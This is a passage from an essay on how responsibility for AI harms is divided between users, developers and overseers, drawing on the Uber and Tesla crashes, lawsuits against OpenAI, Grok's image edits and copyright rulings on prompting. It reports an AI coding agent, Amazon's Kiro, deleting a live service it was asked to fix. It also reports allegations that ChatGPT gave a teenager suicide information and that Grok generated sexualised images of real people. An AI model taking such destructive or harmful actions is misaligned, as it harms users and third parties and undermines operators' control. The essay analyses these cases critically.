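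### Whether anyone can demand it

According to Goetze, if the manager is closely entangled with the leaflet, the patient can demand that she take responsibility, and her refusal might be a further wrong. Kiener thinks taking responsibility is usually optional but can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. He cites Adam Smith, who called it "the highest brutality" to make no apology and offer no atonement.

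The philosopher Elinor Mason disagrees. According to Gogoshin, Mason holds that people can take responsibility for things they did without full control, such as acting on a bias, but have no moral duty to do so. They have a reason to take responsibility only if they value a good relationship with the other person. Mason also limits this responsibility to a person's own actions, which would include posting the leaflet but probably not composing the wrong line. The manager may never have met the patient, so on this view, whether the patient gets an answer might depend on the manager's goodwill.

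That is too little for someone who has followed a clinic's medical advice and fallen ill. Kiener's better solution is to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. He thinks this is fairer than requiring people to accept blame in advance, because it treats them as reasonable agents who can explain themselves. Anyone who takes a job publishing medical advice would agree to answer for it, and patients could hold them to that. Mason's account fits private life better. Someone who carefully checks an AI summary of a recipe but misses an error before sending it to a friend has good reason to apologise, because they care about the friendship.

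### Why the user and not the developer

These accounts give at least as much reason to hold developers responsible as to hold users responsible. Goetze argues that computing professionals are best placed to anticipate harm and to correct a system afterwards, and *Vicarious liability* assigns responsibility to manufacturers. Kiener proposes comparing the people involved by proximity, meaning how close their conduct was to the harm in time and space, and relevance, meaning how important their contribution was. Users usually have greater proximity, but developers may have greater relevance, especially when the user used the system only as it was designed to be used. Kiener does not say how to weigh the two against each other.

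It may not be necessary to choose. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. (He had earlier assumed responsibility gaps only for the sake of argument.) If he is right, it makes sense to divide the duties by who can carry them out. The manager can withdraw the leaflet, warn other patients and explain how the clinic checked it. She cannot explain why the system confused two strengths of tablet, but the developer can investigate that, try to correct it and warn other clinics.

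When several people are responsible, each may wait for another to act. The patient needs one person to approach, and the manager is an obvious choice because she published the leaflet and can be reached at the clinic. This is a reason for her to answer first, but it does not make her answerable for a defect that only the developer could have found or fixed.

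## The view that users are blamed for what companies control

Critics of the AI industry argue that blaming users lets companies escape criticism for their own choices. The clinic manager may be the right person to answer an injured patient first, but that is a poor reason to blame her most. She typed a request and posted a page, while the developer chose the system's training data, safeguards and default behavior, and how to advertise it.

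### Choices that users do not make

Suppose the developer advertises its system with the slogan "Patient-ready leaflets in seconds" and prints a notice in small grey type that doses may be wrong. The slogan encourages the manager to skip checking the doses, even though the notice makes checking them her job. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make this complaint about the line under ChatGPT's text box that tells users it can make mistakes. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and argue that the systems' confident tone leads people to trust them anyway.

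The argument is most persuasive when it compares what each party could change. A more careful manager makes her own patients safer, but a developer that stops the system from printing any dose without a source makes patients safer at every clinic that uses it. If people blame the manager each time, the developer keeps its customers and has little reason to make the change.

Maitra and colleagues add that personal and political accounts of responsibility compete for limited public attention, so shaming users leaves less for regulation. Their evidence comes from the climate debate, where talk of individual lifestyles has displaced talk of policy. AI may be different, because the publicity when courts penalised lawyers for citing invented cases probably taught many people how chatbots fail. Maitra and colleagues object to using such cases to justify weak safeguards, though they accept that those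 lawyers deserved their penalties and do not want to excuse misuse.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern of blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

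Companies can shift blame onto a person by requiring that person to approve what a system does. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that this step often protects the company more than the public. They argue that oversight is real only if the reviewer is told why the system proposes an action and whether it can be undone, has enough time to assess it, and can refuse it in a way the system cannot bypass. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the reviewer must understand how the system works, and doubts that suitable people are always available. A manager who has ten seconds to approve each of an AI agent's emails cannot assess them properly, so the approval step mainly shifts blame to the manager.

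Medsker and Virmani give an example from Amazon. In December 2025, the company's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a fault in a cloud service and deleted the live version of the service to rebuild it. Customers in mainland China lost access for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer had overly broad permissions. Amazon required two people to approve such changes but had not extended this rule to the agent.

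Medsker and Virmani go too far in concluding that Amazon blamed a human for something no human could have prevented. Narrower permissions, which they themselves recommend, would have prevented it. The better criticism is that the engineer was not the only person who could have limited what the agent could do. Whoever let it work without a second approval had more influence over the risk.

### The problem of many hands

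In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that none seems responsible for the result. AI systems have at least as many contributors, and some platforms add more. On Character.AI, people design chatbot characters for others to talk to, so an offensive reply may reflect the company's model, the character's designer or the person chatting. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues analysed 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly from forums about the platform. They found no clear consensus among users on which of the three to hold responsible for unwanted output.

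When responsibility is scattered across many hands, blame is more likely to concentrate on one person, who becomes a moral crumple zone. A patient's family can find the manager, whose name is on the leaflet, but cannot easily find the engineer who chose a default setting or the executive who approved a slogan.

Thompson argued that even when many people contribute to an outcome, individual officials remain responsible for their part unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. By that standard, the size of the developer's team does not excuse the person who approved a dangerous default, and it does not excuse the manager's skim either.

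### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as Uber's safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not assign blame for them.

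Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash.

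Uber's decisions had made an inattentive driver far more dangerous. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. Uber did not program it to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk until after the crash. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard enough to prevent one, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking when that would only soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

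That left Vasquez as the last safeguard, which Uber had also weakened. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so they knew it happened. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

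Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reported that, under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanor once she completed probation.

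Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could have braked, and she broke a rule she knew, so she deserved some blame. But she was the only person to face criminal charges for a death that several people at Uber had made more likely. Uber's later changes indicate how much it had controlled. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In a simulation of the crash, a later version of its software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

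### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

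McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately, leaving Tesla as the defendant in the August 2025 trial. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main criticisms of Autopilot's design: Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. The judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with staged footage. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes the video's statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". In court, Tesla blamed McGee and argued that no driver-assistance system could have prevented the crash.

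The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hoodline (2026) reports compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

It mattered a great deal that the people who sued were bystanders. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the driver dies. If McGee had been hurt and sued Tesla himself, he would have recovered nothing in most states after being found 67% at fault, as Marquette Law School points out. The same division of fault that cost Tesla $243 million would therefore often protect a manufacturer against claims by its own customers.

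In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, according to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reject the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's compensatory damages. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla.

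The jury's percentages do not measure how much moral blame each party deserves. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, stresses that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, so the jury could hold Tesla liable without finding it careless. The punitive award comes closer to expressing blame, because Florida law allows one only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The group argues that the award should fall because Tesla met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse, and was less at fault than the driver. The first two reasons concern Tesla's own conduct and would count in its favour if the facts support them. The third is much weaker, because McGee's search for his phone does not make Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot could operate any better or worse.

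Sometimes, though, the driver did take control from the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Texas man whose Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. To call him a crumple zone, one would have to show that something in the car's design led him to press it.

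### OpenAI's misuse defence

A user can also be the person who is harmed. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, in which he had confided for months, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that, to the extent that any cause could be identified, his "misuse" and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had contributed. It cited terms of use that forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

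Those referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care, but they don't show that Adam was at fault. A 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis is very unlike a user who calmly accepts a risk. The terms of use don't change this, because OpenAI wrote them and few people read such terms. A ban on discussing self-harm protects users only if the system enforces it.

The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable is also hard to accept. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was more than a million people at the time. OpenAI published both statements after Adam's death, so they do not prove what it knew earlier. But with so many users showing these signs, a company that looked for the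 danger could have found it.

Since January 2026, California has barred a related defence in civil cases. A company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence that other people, including the user, were at fault. A second law, in force from the same date, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

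More families have also sued OpenAI over how it built its product. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs in each case would have to show that a different design would probably have prevented the harm.

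### Grok and the sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Users could ask for this publicly, and Grok's account would post the result as a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

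Elon Musk, who controls both companies, replied to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen. He said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated the warning. On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers generate images in public replies, and the following week it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

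Musk was right to blame the users. Someone who tells Grok to undress a classmate intends the wrong and chooses the victim, and xAI's own bad conduct does not make that person a scapegoat. The pen comparison is much less convincing as a defence of the company. Unlike a pen maker, X and xAI could see what users requested and refuse to produce it, and they posted the results on their own network. Before the harm occurred, they could have imposed the restrictions they announced in January.

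Regulators investigated the companies as well as warning users. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later and then ordered it to stop producing the images. The European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February. In the same month, Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. The offence applies to the person who makes the image. A government can therefore punish a user for the request and also investigate the company's safeguards.

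In copyright disputes, courts have also rejected attempts to pass responsibility to users. A Munich court did so in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced.

### Sharing blame without reducing it

Blame, unlike compensation, does not have to add up to a fixed total. If Tesla pays more of the compensation, McGee owes less. But if two people carry a stolen safe out of a house, each is fully to blame for the theft. Likewise, xAI's weak safeguards do not make a user who wanted the image any less guilty.

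A company's conduct reduces a user's blame only if it gives the user an excuse by affecting what the user knew or could do. If the clinic manager believed the slogan about patient-ready leaflets because the developer had hidden the error rates, her mistake is easier to forgive. Vasquez might claim a partial excuse because Uber made her watch the road alone for hours, although this hardly excuses streaming a television show. McGee's excuse depends largely on whether he really believed that the car would stop for him, and on how far Tesla's marketing led him to believe it. Tesla had also repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention.

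Buddeberg finds the same compatibility in the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share responsibility for identifying and discussing the problems that their combined actions create. For Apel, this shared responsibility underlies individual responsibility and does not replace it. Buddeberg also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that blaming individuals for unjust working conditions lets others excuse themselves by claiming ignorance, pointing to their employers or saying they have no power. Young proposed that everyone who takes part in an unjust system also shares a responsibility to help change it. Clinics that use the leaflet system could fairly share such a responsibility, since fifty clinics that threaten to cancel their subscriptions might get the developer to change its defaults, which one manager cannot do alone.

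### Collective accounts of creation

Credit can be spread among many contributors too. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that a collective creates an AI image or text, so it is misleading to ask who created it. The collective can include the user, the people whose work trained the system and even the system itself. How much credit each member is due depends on what they contributed.

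One of their tests is relevance, or how different the output would have been without a given contribution. Handing a painter her brushes makes almost no difference to the painting, but suggesting the composition may make a large one. Another test is control, or how precisely and reliably a contributor can steer the result. A user who types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever appears has little control, because the same words can produce a very different picture the next time. A user who keeps refining the prompt until the picture matches her idea has much more. A third test is originality, which a user can pass with an idea nobody has had before, such as a Donald Trump-shaped cheese wheel rolling down a hill.

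Khosrowi and colleagues treat developers differently. Developers usually have no hand in a particular output, so they are not among its creators, but they have a high-level responsibility for what the system tends to do. This suits the leaflet well. The developer's staff did not write the wrong dose, yet they may be to blame for releasing a system that often gets doses wrong. Extending the account to blame requires some care, because the manager and the other contributors did not all know the same things or have the same choices:

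| Contributor | Credit if the leaflet is good | Blame if a dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Little for a one-line request, more if she kept revising the text to suit her patients | Yes, if she posted it without a proper check |
| The developer's staff | For the system's general ability to write clearly | Yes, if they should have found the tendency to error and did too little about it |
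| People whose medical writing trained the system | Possibly a substantial share | None, because they had no say in how anyone used their work |
| The AI system | Some, according to Khosrowi and colleagues | None, unless it is a moral agent |

The medical writers are in the opposite position from users as the asymmetry thesis describes them. The writers may deserve credit for a good leaflet, but they deserve no blame for a bad one. On this account, a causal contribution can be enough for some credit, but blame still requires knowledge and control.

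Control also has to count differently for blame than for credit. Khosrowi and colleagues treat control as zero-sum, so the less a user has over an output, the more the system has. This is reasonable for dividing credit for a picture. If blame followed the same rule, a user who casually asked Grok to undress a stranger and accepted the first result would be less to blame than one who spent an hour refining it. The second user may be more determined, but both asked for the same wrong, and the number of prompts makes little difference to a victim whose picture is online.

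## Why a prompt may not make an author, and what follows for harm

Copyright law offers a practical test of whether authorship and responsibility for harm depend on the same kind of control. Officials and courts have had to decide whether writing prompts makes a user the author of the output, and a German court has had to decide who is responsible when an output infringes someone else's copyright. If both depended on the same kind of control, a user with too little control to be the author would have a good excuse whenever the output did harm.

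American copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, such as the wording of a poem, but not the idea itself. It also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole author of an image and lost. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the case leaves open whether a person can become an author by prompting.

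### Why the Copyright Office treats prompts as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, given how generally available systems worked in January 2025. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the main steps of the Office's reasoning. Prompts are instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. A very detailed prompt might also contain expression that the user wants to see, but the user does not control what the system does with it. The gaps between what people ask for and what they get show that the system largely determines the expression in the output.

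Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can’t Be Protected By Copyright* describes how the Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. The cat had the glasses and pipe the prompt asked for, but the picture lacked the highly detailed wooden setting. The system filled in the cat's breed and size and added a newspaper held by human hands.

Revising a prompt does not make the user an author, in the Copyright Office's view. The Office compares submitting a new version to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more images to choose from but no more control over any of them. A user who chooses the best one is accepting the system's interpretation of the idea.

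The Office compared prompting to commissioning an artist. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) explains that a person who only describes what a commissioned work should look like is not its joint author, so neither is a person who only describes an image to an AI system. The Office thought the user's claim might be even weaker, since someone who hires a human artist can oversee the work and understand the artist's contribution.

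The Office asks how much of the expression a person determined. An author does not have to do the physical work. In a case the Office cites, a man assembled a series of maps and gave a printing firm detailed directions for combining them. A federal appeals court held that he could be the author, because the printer only had to carry out his directions mechanically. An author also does not have to predict the result. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drip of paint would land, but he carried out the painting himself. The Office accepts that better tools could one day let a prompt determine enough of the expression to make the user an author.

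Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, thinks the conclusion is too broad. Copyright can protect an original combination of ideas, and it protects a novel's plot and sequence of scenes even if a copyist changes every sentence. If a user types in their own detailed plot and the system turns it into a story, the user created part of that story. This seems right, but it gives the user only a thin copyright in the plot and leaves the system's sentences unprotected. The Office already accepts something similar when users upload their own drawing or text and it is still perceptible in the output. The objection hardly helps a clinic manager who types one line asking for a leaflet about a painkiller.

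### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen has a much better claim than the manager. In 2022 he won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with the image generator Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he reported entering prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He picked one, generated variations on it, chose his favourite, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He described his prompts only in general terms, such as subject, tone and style, and refused to disclose their wording because it might be like explaining a magic trick.

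The Office refused to register the whole image. It would have considered registering Allen's own edits if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney generated, but he declined. After two unsuccessful requests for reconsideration, he sued in federal court in Colorado.

Allen argues that the image expresses his own conception and that someone who uses a machine can still be an author. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court accepted the photographer Napoleon Sarony as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Office replies that Sarony posed his sitter, chose the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. Midjourney gave its users no comparable control. One request for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, and Midjourney warned in its guide that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

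Allen also argues that artists may adopt lucky accidents. In 1951 a federal appeals court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation as his own. The Office answers that the slip would still have come from the copyist's hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt expression he never produced. A collector who rejects several attempts before accepting a painting has not painted it, however much effort the collector put in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

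The Office goes too far when it treats the number of prompts as evidence against Allen, reasoning that someone in control would not have had to keep trying. Photographers also take hundreds of pictures to get one they like. The Office points out that nothing in the record shows the first 623 prompts affecting how Midjourney processed the 624th. But they may well have affected Allen, who could see what each wording produced and adjust the next one. The stronger argument against Allen is that nobody can tell how closely the image follows his prompts, because he has kept them secret.

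Allen asked the court in August 2025 to decide the case without a trial, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office requested judgment in its own favor in January 2026. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026. A victory for the Office might not settle the question for current systems, because Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. The Office notes that image models released since early 2025 let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

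If Allen loses, he may still deserve some credit. Effort is one way to earn credit under the asymmetry thesis, but it doesn't count under copyright law. The Office also says it never found that the image lacked sufficient creativity. A refusal to register AI images is therefore poor evidence that users deserve no praise for them.

### A prompter who won and one who lost

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in *Li v. Liu* that a person who had prompted an image generator was the author of the resulting picture. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu, a blogger, had used it to illustrate an article without permission. The court found that Li had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them after seeing early results, so the picture reflected Li's personal choices. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

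The Beijing court also rejected the comparison with a commissioned artist. A painter has a will of their own, so there are two people who might be the author. An AI model has no will, so the court saw only a person using a tool. Köhler similarly views AI systems as instruments, like a shepherd's dog. But the absence of a rival author does not show that the user determined the expression. Someone who picks up a beautiful shell has no rival either, and Allen concedes that doing so may not make them its owner.

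In February 2026, the local court in Munich, AG München, took a position between Beijing's and the Copyright Office's. *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) held that prompting can in principle make someone an author, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output. The case concerned three logos that a man had made with AI for his website and an acquaintance had copied. The man's prompts did not meet the court's test. One was 1,700 characters long, but it mostly asked for qualities such as "modern" and "minimal" and left the choice of shapes to the system. The court considered it no different from a written commission to a human designer. For another logo, he compared his step-by-step revisions to a sculptor's work, but many of them only corrected the system's mistakes or asked for a hand to look "a bit more filigree".

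So courts disagree about how much control a prompt gives, but all of them look for the user's creative choices in the finished work.

### The lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced

Three months earlier, Munich's regional court, LG München I, had considered who is responsible for an AI system's output. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. With web search switched off, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and ChatGPT had returned recognisable versions of them. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics during training.

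According to PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI*, OpenAI argued that users make ChatGPT's outputs and are responsible for them, because ChatGPT produces outputs only in response to prompts. This would have made users responsible for lyrics that OpenAI had chosen as training data, even though users did not know which texts the model had memorised.

The court rejected the argument on 11 November 2025. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics for training, trained the models on them and designed the models' architecture, and that the models had generated the specific content. Förster (2026), a German law professor, explains that the court treated OpenAI as the direct infringer because the company had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. Users who typed a prompt had merely triggered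 the copying.

The operator may lose that control to a user who provokes the output, but not when the prompts are simple, according to a headnote to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). A plausible example of provocation would be a user who pasted in half of a song and tricked the system into ignoring its copyright filter. The threshold does not seem to be low, since the court held OpenAI responsible even for outputs that GEMA's lawyers had obtained from customised versions of ChatGPT, which they had instructed to act as experts able to reproduce any song's lyrics completely.

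The court held OpenAI liable for damages and ordered it to stop reproducing the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment is not final. As of May 2026, the published version listed a pending appeal to Munich's higher regional court.

### Commissioning a painting and commissioning a crime

Copyright infringement shows that a person can be responsible for a text without being its author. Suppose a user tricks ChatGPT into printing a whole song and posts it online. The user wrote none of the song, but that is no defence. The copying is wrongful because the songwriter is the author.

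A person who directs someone else's work may not be its author, but can still be guilty of a crime the other person carries out for them. A patron who asks for a portrait of her mother in a blue dress is not its painter, since the artist decides how to render the face and the folds of the dress. But if she pays the same artist to burn down a rival's gallery, she can be guilty of arson, even if he chooses the night, the fuel and the way in. American federal law punishes a person who "commands, induces or procures" a crime as if they had committed it themselves.

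The contrast with the GEMA case is especially clear in German law, because *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act) began as a criminal law concept. German courts use it to help distinguish the person who commits a crime from one who persuades someone else to commit it. The persuader lacks that control, yet the German criminal code sets the same penalty for both. (Persuasion in this sense requires that another person commit the crime intentionally. If an AI system carries it out, the closer doctrine is innocent agency.) So a user who lacks the control that would make them the direct wrongdoer may still be responsible for having asked.

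These cases differ because authorship depends on who determined the expression, while responsibility for a wrong may depend only on who set a harmful result in motion or ignored a risk of it. A short request can settle that someone will be harmed while leaving nearly all the expression open. Showing that a user was not the author therefore does not show that she was not responsible, although she may have some other excuse.

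The patron's case is easy because she intended the fire. The comparison with arson shows that a manager cannot escape blame for a wrong dose in a leaflet by pointing out that the system wrote it. It does not show that she is to blame, because she asked for an accurate leaflet and there is nothing wrong with that request.

Copyright and responsibility also treat approval differently. The Copyright Office says that approving an AI image does not make it one's own expression. But a newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's libellous letter, even though its editor only approved it. A manager who posts a leaflet after a quick skim is in much the same position as the editor.

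Some philosophers connect authorship and responsibility more closely. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, argues that authorship requires agency and responsibility, which AI systems lack, and *What Makes Creation Human?* takes a similar view. If they are right, every author must be able to answer for the work, but people who are not its authors may have to answer for it too, as a newspaper editor can for an article someone else wrote.

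Copyright is limited evidence about morality, because it exists partly to decide who may stop others from copying. American law even treats an employer as the author of what its employees write as part of their jobs, even if the employer chose none of the words. The copyright cases show that a work's author and the person responsible for it can be different. Whether a user is to blame depends on what that user did and knew.

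### What the prompt settles

One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the harm comes from something the user's prompt specified or from something the system filled in. All twelve owl pitchers were green and shaped like owls because the prompt asked for that, but their exact shapes and eyes varied. If green owl pitchers were somehow harmful, the user would have controlled the harm in every version, even though they authored none of them.

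| What the user does | What the request settles | What the system fills in | Possible basis for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a post that falsely calls a neighbour a thief | The accusation and its target | The wording | Asking for a false accusation |
| Asks for an accurate leaflet about a painkiller | The subject | The wording and the doses | Posting it without a proper check |
| Asks for the words of a song | Which song | The lyrics, from its training data | Publishing them, or tricking the system into printing them |
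| Tells an agent to reduce missed appointments | The goal | The method, including whom to email | Giving it access to private records |

The first user is to blame for making the request, no matter how little control they had over the wording. In the leaflet and agent cases, the harm comes from details the user left open, so blame must rest on something other than the request.

The person who asks for a song fits less neatly. The request determines that the output will be someone else's lyrics, if the system has them, and that is what made the output infringing. Yet asking is usually innocent. People often look up lyrics on sites that may well have a licence, and they have no way of knowing whether OpenAI has one. The Munich court relied on the user's lack of control, but the user's ignorance is a better moral excuse. A user who knows that the operator has no licence and asks a simple question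 anyway is less innocent, despite having no more control over the lyrics.

### When thin control excuses the user

The GEMA ruling gives users some protection. OpenAI wanted the person who entered the prompt to be responsible for the output. If a single prompt were enough for that, the clinic manager would be responsible for composing the wrong dose as well as for posting it, even though the error came from how the developer trained its system. By the Munich court's reasoning, the company that built and runs the system still controls the content when a user makes a simple request. This usefully limits the claim that users are responsible for what they ask for, but no user was a defendant, so the court did not have to decide what a user might owe.

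The protection also covers only the output itself. Suppose the manager's one-line request returns three paragraphs that the system has memorised from a copyrighted drug handbook, and she has no reason to recognise them. If the Munich court is right, the operator is responsible for the copy that appears on her screen. But when she posts the leaflet on the clinic's website, she makes the paragraphs available to the public herself. Under German law, the handbook's publisher could make her take them down even if she had not been careless, but could claim damages from her only if she had acted intentionally or negligently.

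## How people assign credit and blame in experiments

In the copyright cases, officials and judges separated making a text from being responsible for it. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people do the same. They usually ask participants to read a short story, known as a vignette, and rate how much credit or blame someone in it deserves. Different participants read slightly different versions. If people judge as *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* says they should, a user who relies on AI will lose credit for a good result but keep the blame for a bad one. Their judgments may depend on whether the user publishes a text, orders a crime or leaves an agent to work alone.

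### Early studies of AI art and driverless cars

In 2018 a portrait that the Paris art collective Obvious had made with AI sold at Christie's for $432,500. For *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues wrote vignettes inspired by the sale. Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI that was an artist in its own right. The second group assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the AI and the technologist who created its learning algorithm. This happened whether the picture succeeded or broke copyright law, so the wording shifted credit and blame in the same direction. The human artist in the story had trained the system, which is more than most chatbot users do.

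Experiments on driverless cars gave mixed results. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which people blamed human drivers more than automated cars when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites others in which people blamed the automated systems more than the humans.

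### Publishing a post that AI wrote

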